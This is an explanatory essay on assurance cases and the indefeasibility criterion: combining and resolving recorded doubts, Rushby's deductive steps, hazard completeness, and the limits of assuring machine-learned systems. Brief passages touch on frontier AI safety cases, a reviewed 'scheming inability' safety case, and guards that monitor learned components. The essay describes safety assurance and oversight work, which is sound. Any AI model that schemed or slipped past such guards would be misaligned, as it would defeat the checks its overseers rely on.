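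Suppose developers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code. They are 95% confident of this from testing and 90% confident from automatic analysis. Each subclaim supports the conclusion separately, so the conclusion is false only if both are wrong. If the two methods fail independently, the doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, whereas the bound adds the two doubts to get 15%. The developers must justify independence in the side-claim, and if they are only 90% confident of it, their overall confidence falls to just under 90%. For subclaims that cover separate hazards, the new method instead takes an average weighted by each hazard's share of the risk.

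The old bound is still correct for deductive steps, and it is the most cautious choice when nobody knows how the subclaims are related. But it is often uninformative. The 2025 report re-examines an argument by Barrett and colleagues that a dangerous AI function will be out of service within a week of an attack. Operators must detect the attack, revise the safety case and take the system offline, and the confidence in these steps was 48%, 81% and 56% respectively. The doubts add up to 115%, so the bound gives zero confidence. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so multiplying them is exactly right and gives about 22%.

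Small doubts still add up even when the bound is given up as a general method, and a hundred unrelated ways to fail are still worse than ten. Assessors cannot calculate p from the diagram and compare it with 1%, because, as the 2024 paper stresses, the absolute values these methods produce carry little significance. The methods are mainly useful for comparing arguments, or parts of one argument. Assessors still have to judge for themselves whether the open doubts together use up the margin.

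### Which decision, and whose

The threshold depends on the benefit and the loss, which differ from person to person. A manufacturer might put the loss from an unsafe system at 19 instead of 99, because other people would bear most of the harm. Its threshold is then 1/20, or 5%. With p at 1.1%, the manufacturer would deploy, but a regulator who counted the whole loss would not. The same three doubts change the regulator's decision but not the manufacturer's, so anyone who declares a case indefeasible should say which decision they mean and whose losses they counted.

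If managers have already decided to deploy regardless of what anyone finds, a doubt could never change their decision, and every case would trivially meet the criterion. The organisations that assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" were close to this. "Could change the decision" therefore has to mean that the doubt would change it under a standard set beforehand.

Bloomfield and Rushby note in the later manifesto that the confidence needed depends on the claim and on the decision. A case may be good enough for a small decision before it is good enough for a large one. Suppose p is 1.1%, and the owner of the tanks proposes to fit the valve controller to one tank for a month, with a technician beside it who can close the valve by hand. The benefit is smaller, say 0.1, but the technician limits the harm, so the loss is only 1.9. The threshold is 0.1 / (0.1 + 1.9), or 5%. Since p is well below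 this, the three doubts that ruled out full deployment don't rule out the trial, which may settle some of them.

However, the trial needs its own argument because new doubts now matter, such as whether the technician can tell that the valve has stuck and reach it in time. If the technician can't do both, the loss is much larger than 1.9 and the threshold is much lower. Even a small trial can also cause irreversible harm.

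Aircraft certification involves a similar sequence of decisions on a much larger scale. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) put the lifetime of an aircraft type at 100 million flights or more, while flight tests before certification might provide only 1,000. They rely on a result by Strigini and Povyakalo, who make worst-case assumptions about how often a faulty system would fail. If the assurance case makes people at least 90% confident that the aircraft has no critical faults, a run of failure-free flights gives them good grounds to expect about ten times as many failure-free flights in total.

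By that rule, 1,000 test flights support about 10,000 in all. The first decision only has to cover, say, the first six months and the few aircraft in service by then. If those flights have no critical failure, the total they support rises to about 100,000, and three more steps bring it to 100 million. At each step people can decide again with more evidence, provided airlines report failures promptly and somebody has the power to stop the flights. The US Federal Aviation Administration used that power in January 2013, when it grounded the Boeing 787 because of problems with its batteries.

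## Closing the argument by resolving every recorded doubt

Before developers can be confident that no credible doubt remains, they must resolve the doubts they have already recorded. This is the easier part of meeting the criterion, because software can check much of it. Bloomfield and Rushby include a procedure for resolving recorded doubts in Assurance 2.0, their method for building and assessing assurance cases. Its software tool, Clarissa/ASCE, displays a case as a diagram of claims, reasoning steps and evidence.

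### The life of a doubt

A reviewer may first record a doubt as a red oval on the diagram, pointing at whatever they distrust, with a note such as "I think there is something wrong here". Bloomfield and colleagues treat this as a defeater that nobody has investigated yet. Later, the developers either dismiss it as unwarranted or sharpen it into a specific claim, which they investigate in a small separate argument called a subcase.

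Suppose a reviewer is uneasy about the valve controller's test results and, after some thought, claims that the test oracle used the wrong pressure limit. The developers compare the oracle's limit with the specification. If the limits match, the developers have refuted the defeater and the original argument stands. Otherwise, they have sustained it and must correct the oracle and rerun the tests. If the valve then fails a test, they must repair the controller too. Once they have changed the case or the system so that the defeater no longer applies, they mark it "addressed". If the flaw is real but insignificant, they can instead accept it as a residual doubt and record their reasons.

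Developers can also refute a defeater by attaching a second one to it. The second defeater needs its own grounds, because "it is not true that the oracle is wrong" only repeats the original claim. For example, the grounds might be that the reviewer relied on a printout of the oracle's settings that predates the final tests.

Refuted and addressed defeaters stay in the file as commentary, since a later assessor may well have the same doubts. An addressed defeater can be confusing because it criticises an argument that no longer exists, so the developers should explain what was wrong and what they changed. Because a full refutation can be tedious, Bloomfield and Rushby also let developers who are satisfied that a defeater is wrong leave the refutation unfinished, explain why, and mark the defeater "addressed" by hand. The label can therefore mean either that the developers fixed a real fault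 or that they didn't finish refuting a defeater they judged wrong, and an assessor has to read the explanation to find out which.

Good explanations may be hard to find. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and concluded that people document defeaters in a largely ad hoc way. They propose a standard card that records who raised the doubt and how, which version of the system it concerns, why people dismissed it or what they did about it, what risk remains, and what should prompt them to look at it again. They have tried the card on two systems but not yet studied how well it works for other users.

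### How a doubt spreads through the argument

In Assurance 2.0, every claim has one of three values: true, false or unsupported. "True" means only that the argument below the claim is complete and unchallenged. The values start at the bottom of the diagram and spread upwards.

| Part of the argument | Effect |
|---|---|
| Claim with nothing below it | The claim is unsupported |
| Assumption that the developers have declared and justified | The assumption is true |
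| Evidence | The claim describing the evidence is true if the evidence is present, otherwise unsupported |
| Reasoning step | The claim above is true if all its subclaims and its side-claim are true, otherwise unsupported |
| Ordinary defeater that is false | None |
| Ordinary defeater that is true or unsupported | The claim it challenges is unsupported |
| Defeater accepted as a residual doubt | None, because it counts as false |
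| Exact defeater, which states the negation of the claim it challenges | The claim has the opposite value, or is unsupported if the defeater is |

A single uninvestigated doubt about the oracle is therefore enough to make the top claim unsupported, however much other evidence there is.

Evidence needs a further judgement, because developers want to know what it means as well as what it is. A test log may show that the valve closed in every test, but does it support the claim that the controller works? One way to decide is to compare how probable the log would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

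log [ P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false) ]

Suppose a clean log has a probability of 0.99 if the controller works and 0.1 if it does not. With base-10 logarithms, the measure is about 1, which favours the claim. If a faulty oracle would pass almost anything, both probabilities might be 0.99, and the measure would then be 0. The claim counts as true if the measure is strongly positive, unsupported if it is near zero, and false if it is strongly negative. People have to estimate the probabilities, or at least think about them informally, and decide what counts as strong.

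It may seem odd that a false subclaim makes the claim above it unsupported and not false. A reasoning step has the form

if the side-claim and all the subclaims are true, then the claim above them is true.

This gives no information about what happens when a subclaim is false. If the developers of the valve controller deliver a different program from the one they tested, their argument fails, but the delivered program may still close the valve every time. Concluding that it doesn't would be denying the antecedent, the fallacy of inferring "if not A, then not B" from "if A, then B". Similarly, an ordinary defeater that proves true, such as the one about the oracle, defeats the argument but doesn't show that its conclusion is false.

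Sometimes the subclaims are exactly equivalent to the claim above them, so it would be legitimate to pass "false" upwards. The tool does not do this because it does not interpret the wording of claims. The developers can use an exact defeater instead, but they must themselves declare that it exactly negates the claim.

When a defeater leaves a claim unsupported, the developers have to finish investigating the defeater if it is also unsupported, or revise the main argument and perhaps the system if it is true. Bloomfield and colleagues noted in May 2024 that the tool did not yet support reasoning with false claims, but Bloomfield and Rushby later described a plug-in that assesses arguments with defeaters by these rules.

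### The new electric light

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the rules with an electrician who has installed a new light. The top claim is that the light is OK, and the three subclaims are that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. A side-claim is that nothing else needs to be considered. If all four are true, so is the top claim.

Somebody then challenges the side-claim, objecting that checking the three parts is not enough because the light may work now and fail soon. This defeater has three possible grounds: the bulb may soon wear out, or the switch or the wiring may soon fail. Any one of these would sustain the defeater, so they are joined with "or", whereas the original subclaims were joined with "and".

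The authors develop only the part about the bulb. They attach an exact defeater claiming that the bulb has a long life, which they can support by showing either that it is an LED or that its label promises 10,000 hours. In the example it is an LED, and the values spread as follows:

1. The evidence shows that the bulb is an LED, so "the bulb has a long life" is true.
2. This is the exact negation of "the bulb is OK now but will soon wear out", which is therefore false.
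3. Nobody has investigated how long the switch and the wiring will last, so the claims that they will soon fail are unsupported.
4. None of the three grounds is true, so the defeater is unsupported.
5. An unsupported defeater still counts against the claim it challenges, so the side-claim is unsupported, and so is the top claim.

The investigation has shown that the original case left out a reasonable concern, though not that the light will fail soon. In the revised case, "OK" means that the light works today and will go on working for a stated time, given a stated pattern of use. One branch of the argument covers the present, and another covers the future by turning the grounds for doubt into claims that the bulb, the switch and the wiring will all last. The developers can then mark the defeater "addressed". In practice they would not need such a long investigation. As soon as they recognised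 the problem, they could sustain the defeater by assuming that the light might fail in the near future, and then revise the case.

Suppose instead that the developers had investigated the switch and the wiring and found that both would last for decades. All three grounds would be false, but the defeater would still be unsupported, because under the published rules a step joined by "or" makes the claim above it true if any ground is true and otherwise leaves it unsupported. This is sensible, because ruling out three ways for the light to fail soon does not rule out a fourth, such as damp getting into the fitting. To refute the defeater, the developers would have to argue that the light will last, with a side-claim that nothing else will make it fail.

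### From valid to indefeasibly sound

Bloomfield and colleagues use six terms for the condition of an argument. The tool can determine whether three of them apply, once people have entered the claims and recorded their objections.

| Term | Meaning | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Some claim is unsupported, some part is disconnected, or some defeater is still active | Tool |
| Closed | None of these problems remains | Tool |
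| Valid | Every claim rests on further claims that end in evidence, assumptions or accepted residual doubts | Tool |
| Deductively valid | In addition, the subclaims and side-claim of every reasoning step guarantee the claim above | People |
| Sound | In addition, the justifications are convincing, the evidence is strong enough, and the assumptions and residual doubts are acceptable | People |
| Indefeasibly sound | In addition, no credible new information would change the judgement that the argument is sound | People |

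Validity here concerns only the form of the argument. Suppose the developers of the valve controller support "the valve always closes" with the single subclaim "the controller's casing is grey", and attach a photograph. Because the photograph is present, the subclaim counts as true, and so does the claim above it. The argument is valid and closed, though plainly absurd. It is not deductively valid, because a grey casing does not guarantee that the valve always closes.

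A deductively valid argument may be unsound. For example, the developers could reason correctly from a worthless coverage report. The keypad developers might have judged their argument sound, but it was not indefeasibly sound, because the nurse's remark was enough to change that judgement.

In practice, some steps cannot be fully deductive. Bloomfield and Rushby allow exceptions where strictly necessary, provided the developers record the gap as an assumption or a residual doubt and justify accepting it.

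The tool treats every step as sound until somebody attaches a defeater. Its designers chose this over a box for people to tick when they had judged a step to be sound, because a defeater can record the reasons for an objection. The drawback is that a step ten engineers have checked looks the same on the diagram as one nobody has read. Developers who use the tool should probably keep a separate record of who reviewed each step.

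### Grading the doubts that remain

Accepting a defeater as a residual doubt has the same effect on the diagram as refuting it, since both make it false. A team in a hurry could close a case by accepting everything it had not resolved. To prevent this, Bloomfield and Rushby require developers to justify each acceptance by its risk, meaning the likelihood that they were wrong to accept the doubt combined with the worst that could follow. They use four grades:

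- Significant: the doubt alone exceeds the threshold for concern, so the developers must eliminate or reduce it.
- Minor: the doubt alone is below the threshold, but many like it might together exceed it.
- Manageable: the developers have kept the number and combined severity of a class of minor doubts below the threshold.
- Negligible: many doubts of this kind are below the threshold even when taken together, as with warnings about programming style.

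Only manageable and negligible doubts may remain at the final assessment. The tool can count the doubts in each grade, but people have to assign the grades and choose the threshold. For now, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend expert review for this and hope that historical data will eventually help.

Some risks are hard to estimate. Developers may not know how much harm could follow if engineers wrongly dismiss an alarm from an automatic code analyser, but they can collect statistics on how often this happens. If one dismissed alarm in a hundred hides a real fault, 300 dismissed alarms hide about three. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest recording such small, repeated concerns as residual doubts, because their combined effect is easy to miss when each appears only as a slight reduction in confidence somewhere in the argument.

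The developers are stricter with doubts about the reasoning. If a step seems correct but its written justification is unconvincing, they may sometimes accept that as a residual doubt, though a better justification is preferable. If they suspect the step itself is wrong, they have to investigate.

### Which doubts to resolve first

The developers must deal with every active defeater before the case can close, but a bad order can waste a lot of work. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, propose an order for companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models:

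1. Resolve defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, such as an objection to a reasoning step.
2. Resolve those that would require the widest changes to the argument or the system, because such changes can make work on other parts useless.
3. Rank the rest by a score.

The score is

(w₁ × P + w₂ × I) / (w₃ × E),

where P is the probability that the developers will sustain the defeater, I is the increase in confidence in the top claim if they refute it, and E is the effort of finding out. All three range from 0 to 1, and the team chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ beforehand.

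Barrett and colleagues apply this to their argument that operators will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week of an attack. One defeater is that new kinds of cyberattack have gone unnoticed for weeks, which casts doubt on the evidence that monitoring will detect them within a day. Another is that managers under pressure to keep the system online have ignored the shutdown procedure. Neither defeater challenges a reasoning step, and the two would need changes of roughly similar size, so their ranking depends on the score. The figures are hypothetical, and all the weights are 1.

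| Defeater | P | I | E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks go unnoticed | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Managers ignore the shutdown procedure | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The developers should therefore investigate the unnoticed attacks first. To find I, Barrett and colleagues multiply the confidence in each part of the argument, including 80% for the side-claim, which gives 17% overall. Refuting the first defeater would raise this to 25%, and refuting the second would raise it to 20%. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplying these confidences, but doing so makes little difference here because I is small. Without I, the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81. Barrett and colleagues notice the imbalance and advise teams to test how the choice of weights affects the ranking.

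The formula also adds the probability that a defeater is right to a benefit that the developers gain only if it is wrong, so the score isn't an expected benefit. It treats defeaters as independent, although one test might settle two of them, or repairing one might make another irrelevant. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it for later work. The score probably works best as a rough guide for a team with a long list of defeaters, and the first two rules seem more useful because they don't depend on invented numbers.

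### When a closed case is not indefeasible

An indefeasible case has to be closed. While a recorded defeater is active, nobody has established whether it could change the decision, so people cannot be confident that it won't. But a case can be closed without being indefeasible, and the names of automated checks can lead readers to confuse the two.

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) translates assurance cases into a logic program and checks them with a solver. One check tests whether a case is "indefeasibly justified", meaning that the top claim follows from the argument and evidence and no defeater is unresolved. If the check fails, the solver lists the unresolved defeaters. The check is useful, but it can find only defeaters that somebody has recorded.

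The solver can detect some omissions if people tell it what to look for. In a case for ArduCopter, an open-source drone system, Murugesan and colleagues wrote a rule that every listed assessment must be complete, and the solver found a security assessment not marked as complete. Their paper also describes a case meant to persuade a father that a student called Tim is a safe driver for his son. It covers Tim's driving but omits the condition of his car. If nobody records a doubt about the car or writes a rule about cars, the case can pass the check for being "indefeasibly justified" even if the brakes are worn out.

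A case with no recorded doubts is closed as soon as the rest of the diagram is complete. Suppose two teams prepare cases for the same keypad. The first records no doubts and closes its case that afternoon. The second spends a week on a hospital ward, notices that disinfectant is wearing away the print, and must leave its case open until it finds a more durable ink. An assessor who checked only whether each case was closed would approve the first team's keypad, although its print wears off just as quickly.

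## Arguing that nothing has been left out

When developers have resolved every doubt on record, they still have to argue that the record is complete. Critics object that nobody can know they have thought of all the "unknown unknowns". Rushby accepts that certainty is impossible, but answers that developers can write each step of the argument so that, if anything is missing, some stated claim must be false. They can then look for evidence for that claim, as they would for any other.

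### Why Rushby wants deductive steps

Many engineers accept a step in an assurance case if its subclaims strongly suggest the claim above them. Rushby calls such steps inductive, a word that has other meanings in mathematics and logic. He wants a finished case to contain only deductive steps, whose subclaims and side-claim, if true, guarantee the claim above.

If the developers of the valve controller omitted the subclaim that the devices run the tested program, the other two subclaims would support the conclusion that the valve always closes but would not guarantee it. Accepting such a step means accepting that there may be an exception. Any such exception is a defeater, so a case that includes such a step can hardly be indefeasible.

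Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, gives the argument in general form. Write the inductive step as

p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ suggest c.

Presumably there is some further statement, a, that would turn the suggestion into a guarantee:

a and p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ guarantee c.

If nobody can imagine a missing premise that would make the conclusion follow, the step is probably fallacious. If the developers know what the missing premise is, they should add it to the argument. If they know only that something is missing, they cannot tell how much doubt it represents.

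The last part of this argument doesn't always hold, because people can sometimes measure how reliable an inference is without knowing its exceptions. If 97 out of 100 controllers that passed a set of tests had later worked, the developers would have a fair idea of how much to doubt the inference, even if nobody had explained why the other three failed. But such a record is evidence, so the case should include the record itself, and not just a feeling that the step is fairly convincing, so that a reviewer can question it.

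Rushby also has a practical reason for wanting every step to be deductive. Real cases are too large for anyone to understand at once, so reviewers have to check them one step at a time, which they can do if the steps are deductive. If a step has an acknowledged gap, a reviewer must judge how much the gap matters, and may have to search the rest of the case to see whether the developers dealt with it elsewhere. Some developers try to make up for gaps by adding claims meant to raise confidence. Rushby cites Hawkins and colleagues, who found that people add these "just in case" and produce "voluminous, rambling, ad infinitum arguments".

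The demand applies only to the finished case. Early on, developers will not have found all the subclaims they need, and Rushby recommends that they treat their steps as inductive until they have.

Rushby follows natural language deductivism, which treats informal arguments as attempts at deductive ones but starts from premises that are only plausible. The conclusion is therefore only plausible, even though the steps are deductive. All the uncertainty enters at the bottom of the argument, where people judge whether the evidence is strong enough to support the lowest claims.

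One of Rushby's examples shows why people have to judge that evidence carefully. Somebody draws a card from a shuffled pack and reports that it is an ace. The report raises the probability that the card is the ace of hearts from 1/52 to 1/4. The ace of hearts is red, yet the probability that the card is red stays at 1/2. So evidence can support a claim without supporting something the claim implies. Rushby replies that "ace of hearts" combines two claims, and that a reviewer should have noticed that there is evidence for only one of them.

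### Lists of parts and lists of hazards

Many steps in an assurance argument divide a claim over a list of items, such as components. For example, developers might argue that a program never halts with a run-time error because none of its components does. This works for run-time errors but not for every property. An aircraft can be unsafe even though its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe, because safety also depends on how the parts work together.

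In Rushby's timing example, a system must respond within 10 milliseconds and has three subsystems that take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds. If they run one after another, they take at most 9 milliseconds in total, which leaves 1 millisecond for the mechanism that connects them. The step from the subsystems' limits to the system's limit is deductive once a side-claim states that the subsystems run one after another and that the connecting mechanism takes at most 1 millisecond. If the mechanism takes 2 milliseconds, the system may need 11 even though every subsystem meets its limit.

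The developers can be sure that there is no fourth subsystem because they designed the system, but they cannot be sure in the same way that they have found every hazard (a circumstance that could lead to harm). Suppose they have identified three hazards for the valve controller: a stuck pressure sensor, a loss of power and a jammed valve. They show that the design deals with each one and conclude that the controller is safe. This follows only if there is no fourth hazard, such as corrosion in the pipe that leads to the sensor.

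Rushby adds a side-claim that these are the only hazards. This makes the step deductive, because a system is safe if its developers have eliminated or adequately controlled every hazard. Anyone who suspects a fourth hazard now has reason to doubt the side-claim rather than the step. To support the side-claim, the developers describe which method they used to look for hazards, how diligently they applied it, and how well it has worked in the past.

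The side-claim covers more than the individual items on the list. Bloomfield and Rushby require developers to consider hazards in combination too, such as a power failure while the valve is jammed. Safety measures can also create hazards. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of engineers who add a fire suppression system to an electronics bay and must then consider what happens if that system fails. The engineers have to repeat the analysis until it leads to no further changes.

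### Too little evidence and broken evidence

Rushby's distinction between graduated and noetic defeat also helps judge the evidence for a side-claim. More work of the same kind reduces a graduated doubt, such as whether there are enough tests, but not a noetic one, such as whether the test oracle is faulty.

Even for graduated doubts, gathering more of the same kind of evidence can become impractical. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing alone would take about 115,000 years to support a claimed rate of one critical failure in a billion hours. Adding a method with different weaknesses is often better. Testing can examine many properties of a program but only on some of its possible runs, whereas static analysis, in which a tool examines the program without running it, covers all runs but only a few properties.

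Noetic doubts require a different kind of evidence or a narrower claim. Evidence about the oracle belongs in the same step as the test results, because the results mean little without it. A check that the tested program is the one installed can support a separate subclaim.

Rushby illustrates the value of such evidence with an alternative to the logarithmic measure of how well evidence E supports a claim C:

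[P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)]

The measure is 1 if the evidence could occur only when the claim is true, and 0 if the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. In his example, a program has passed its tests and been formally verified, which means checked mathematically against its specification. He then adds an assessment that the specification is testable, which makes a correct oracle more likely. The probability that the program is correct hardly changes, but the measure rises from 0.49 to 0.76.

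A hazard analysis can be open to both kinds of doubt. The doubt is graduated if two analysts spent a week on it when four analysts and a month would have been better. If they worked from drawings of an earlier design, the doubt is noetic, and more time with the same drawings would not help.

The side-claim therefore lets developers treat a possible missing hazard, and the gap it would leave in the argument, as a degree of doubt about the analysis. They can reduce that doubt and decide how much of it to accept, but reducing it does not make a missed hazard less harmful. Even if the analysts were 99% likely to find every hazard, the controller may have no protection against the corroded pipe if they missed it.

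### Objections to deductive arguments

Rushby reports that some researchers (Cassano, Maibaum and Grigorova; Chechik and colleagues) think assurance arguments cannot be deductive because of complexity and uncertainty. He rejects this view "emphatically" because he thinks the whole point of an assurance case is to manage complexity and uncertainty. He argues that in a deductive case people know where the uncertainty is and can estimate it, whereas in an inductive case it could be anywhere.

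Both sides expect some doubt to remain, and they disagree mainly about where in the case to record it. In his 2017 paper, Rushby admits that "from a strict viewpoint" all assurance cases are inductive, because nobody is omniscient. An inductive label warns readers at the exact step where the reasoning might fail. Readers of a deductive case might see that every step is valid and forget how much depends on one side-claim about hazards. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend an inductive label for the exceptional steps that developers cannot make deductive.

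A deeper objection comes from the philosophy of science. By the law of thermal expansion, a metal bar's change in length is proportional to its change in temperature. But this holds only if nothing rigid encases part of the bar, nobody is hammering one end flat, and so on. The philosopher Carl Hempel called such conditions provisos. Nobody can list them all, so a law with any finite number of provisos seems to be true only for the most part. If scientific laws always have exceptions, engineers who rely on them seem to have no right to call their own steps deductive.

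Hempel thought that provisos raised a real problem for how scientists understand and test theories. Rushby reports that others disagree, including Hempel's student Suppe, and that Earman, Roberts and Smith reject the problem outright. Their reply may be right about science, but it does not help engineers much. Even if the laws of physics have no exceptions, anyone who applies one to a particular bar still has to establish that nothing is squeezing it.

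Provisos also affect steps that seemed complete, because a complete list of parts can still leave out assumptions about them. In the timing example, the developers know that there are three subsystems, but they may not have noticed that another program sometimes uses the same processor and slows all three down.

Rushby treats provisos in the same way as hazards. The developers state their assumptions, claim they are sufficient, and give evidence for that claim. He expects some philosophers to call this hubris, and he agrees that in the abstract nobody can be sure of having found every assumption. But he prefers it to the inductive alternative, which he paraphrases as "this claim holds under these provisos, but there may be others". That statement is safer because it is almost impossible to refute, but this also leaves a reviewer very little to examine.

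### What the side-claim changes

In one sense it is too easy to make a step deductive. Developers can repair any step by adding the side-claim "if the subclaims are true, so is the claim above them". The absurd argument about the valve controller's grey casing then becomes deductively valid:

1. The casing is grey.
2. If the casing is grey, the valve always closes.
3. Therefore the valve always closes.

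Moving all the doubt into the second line has not reduced it. A side-claim is useful only if people can find evidence for or against it without first knowing whether the conclusion is true. "These are the only hazards" is better in this respect, because a reviewer can ask who looked for hazards and how.

The evidence may still be weaker than it sounds. Suppose the developers report that analysts have used the same method on 20 similar systems and never missed a serious hazard. A method that misses a serious hazard in 10% of projects would have about a 12% chance of 20 successes in a row (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). To be 95% confident that the method misses a serious hazard in fewer than 1% of projects, the developers would need about 300 projects with no misses. All 300 systems would also have to be old enough for any missed hazards to have come to light, and no such record exists for a new kind of system.

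Rushby's side-claim moves the completeness problem to a place where people can inspect it, but does not solve it. A hazard that nobody noticed before the developers wrote the side-claim is still unnoticed afterwards, and the evidence about their method can also have gaps.

Requiring a side-claim that the list of doubts is complete is still an improvement. The keypad developers eliminated six doubts without having to mention that there might be a seventh. If they had needed a side-claim that there were only six, they would have had to explain how they knew. A reviewer who read that three engineers had discussed the design for an afternoon, and that none of them had visited a hospital, could have rejected the side-claim without thinking of disinfectant. A reviewer normally has to name a specific doubt to challenge a case, but can challenge this side-claim just by showing that the search for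 doubts was poor.

Rushby advises developers to justify indefeasibility "as rigorously as feasible" but admits he does not see how to measure this. Developers using the criterion therefore know which claim they must support, but not how much searching is enough.

Developers can sometimes avoid making a list. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. The core does not contain enough fissile material for a nuclear explosion, so a meltdown cannot cause one however it brings the fuel together, even in a way nobody has thought of. Developers therefore don't have to list every way this might happen and show that each is unlikely.

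Developers can also set a limit that covers many possibilities at once. Nuclear engineers design for the largest credible tsunami or the heaviest projectile that might hit the building, which they call design basis events. If a wall withstands a ten-metre wave, nobody has to list the smaller ones. Somebody still has to judge which waves are credible and whether floods, earthquakes and projectiles are the right hazards to consider, but there is much less to list.

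### When nobody can list the possibilities

Rushby writes that systematically considering every contingency "requires that the space of possibilities is knowable and enumerable". In other words, people must be able to find out what could happen and list it, at least by kind.

He thinks that conventional aircraft meet this condition, partly because engineers and regulators have made sure that they do. Air flow over a wing is well understood, pilots are trained and disciplined, and regulators insist on predictable software. For example, an aircraft needs different control laws, the rules that move its control surfaces, for slow flight in dense air and fast flight in thin air. A single program could adapt continuously, but regulators consider this too unpredictable, so manufacturers use as many as 30 separate control laws, each certified individually, with complex rules for switching between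 them.

Self-driving cars do not meet the condition so easily. Their vision systems depend on machine learning, in which a program acquires its behaviour from examples and its internal workings are opaque. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of critical components, which they consider infeasible for learned ones. Developers can list every number in a neural network, but they cannot say what requirement each one must meet for the car to stop for pedestrians, so they have no subclaims to put in place of the 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds.

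The list of hazards is also open, because other road users do unexpected things. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has objected to deductive cases, arguing that such systems operate in an open world. His objection seems strongest against a side-claim that the developers have found every hazard on public roads. They can write that side-claim, but it is hard to see what evidence would be enough to support it.

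Hazards depend on where people use a system, and the developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know where that will be, because other companies build the model into their own products. A tutor for schoolchildren and an assistant that suggests drug doses might use the same model but have very different hazards. Until somebody specifies a use, the claim "these are the only hazards" has no definite meaning. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest analysing a range of representative applications in detail and leaving much of the hazard analysis to the people who build each product. They also doubt that design basis events will be easy to find for AI. Engineers can rank waves by height, but there is no obvious worst request to a chatbot that covers all the milder ones.

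In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) mainly recommend relying less on the learned component. They think attention has wrongly shifted from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". They would put a guard around the learned component, meaning a simpler mechanism that checks its behaviour and intervenes when necessary. If a learned program controlled the heating of the tank, for example, the ordinary valve controller could still close the valve whenever the pressure passed the limit. The argument for safety would then depend mainly on the valve controller, whose possible failures are much easier to list.

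Rushby's 2017 paper gives a formula for the benefit. If the main component fails on a fraction f of demands, and the guard has a probability q of containing a fault, the two together fail on at most f × q of demands. With f at one in a thousand and q at 10%, this limit is one in ten thousand. But the two estimates may not be independent, in which case people have to choose more cautious figures.

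Guards work best when they can measure what matters directly. A pressure sensor is enough for a valve, but a guard on a self-driving car has to detect pedestrians, which may also require machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, argue that nobody can assure that learned perception builds an accurate picture of the world. Rushby suggests partial checks, such as using a map to predict that there should be a petrol station on the left and seeing whether the vision system reports one. A correct report shows that the system is interpreting its surroundings, but not that it will detect a child behind a parked van.

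For systems that fall short of his condition, Rushby would still require that nothing be overlooked but would accept weaker evidence. This makes sense when people know what they are uncertain about. If ice blocks an aircraft's airspeed sensors, the autopilot can estimate the speed from satellite positioning and recent readings. The estimate is poor evidence, but it addresses a known question. It is less clear that accepting weaker evidence helps when the list of questions is incomplete.

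Better models of the environment may make the list more complete. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, recommend causal models, which represent how conditions in the system and its environment lead to particular effects. They think these models allow more rigorous statements about whether safety requirements are complete, but expect some uncertainty to remain because the systems and their environments are so complex.

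Developers can also narrow the claim. A driverless shuttle that travels at walking pace inside a fenced site, where the operator controls which vehicles and people may enter, will meet far fewer kinds of situation than a car on a public road. Its developers might be able to support a side-claim that they have found all the hazards there. They would need a new side-claim before the shuttle left the site.

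## Challenging the claim that no credible doubt remains

When the developers have closed a case and argued that nothing is missing, reviewers who did not write it should look for a credible doubt that could change the decision. The developers have already looked for one, but confirmation bias may have affected their search. Rushby thinks the best protection is vigorous examination by several reviewers with different points of view, organised as a search for defeaters.

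### What a reviewer does

Each reviewer should form a view before hearing from the rest of the team or reading the developers' analysis, and the team should discuss the case only afterwards, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. A reviewer of the valve controller, for example, would list its hazards before opening the developers' list of three. If the reviewer's list includes corrosion in the sensor pipe, the developers have to explain why theirs does not. A reviewer who read the developers' list first might only check that the design deals with those three hazards.

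The reviewers then attack the argument one step at a time, including side-claims such as "these are the only hazards". Rushby illustrates the process with the argument that Socrates is mortal because he is a man and all men are mortal. A reviewer who owns a CD called "The Immortal James Brown" objects that not all men are mortal, and the developers reply that James Brown is dead. Another reviewer complains that the argument gives no evidence that all men are mortal. The developers then define "mortal" as living no more than 200 years and cite records of human lifespans. A third reviewer doubts that Socrates was a real person. The CD objection is silly and quick to answer, but the complaint about evidence improves the argument, because historical records can support the revised claim.

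Reviewers can also write a counter-case, a structured argument (with its own evidence) that the developers' case does not justify deployment. This is useful when no single objection is decisive. Several small doubts may look harmless in a list of comments, but a counter-case can show that together they are enough to reverse the decision.

The challenge succeeds if the reviewers produce a credible doubt, or a set of them, that could change the decision and that the case does not answer. The doubt need not turn out to be correct. Suppose a reviewer asks whether a valve's grease thickens in frost, and nobody knows. If a week of tests then shows that the grease stays soft, the developers have refuted the doubt, but they had still declared the case indefeasible too early.

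### Nuisance doubts

Critics of the criterion worry that it lets reviewers raise implausible doubts endlessly, and that developers will fill their cases with answers to such doubts in case someone raises them. For the valve controller, a reviewer could object that a meteorite might hit the tank, or that every technician on the site might fall ill on the same day.

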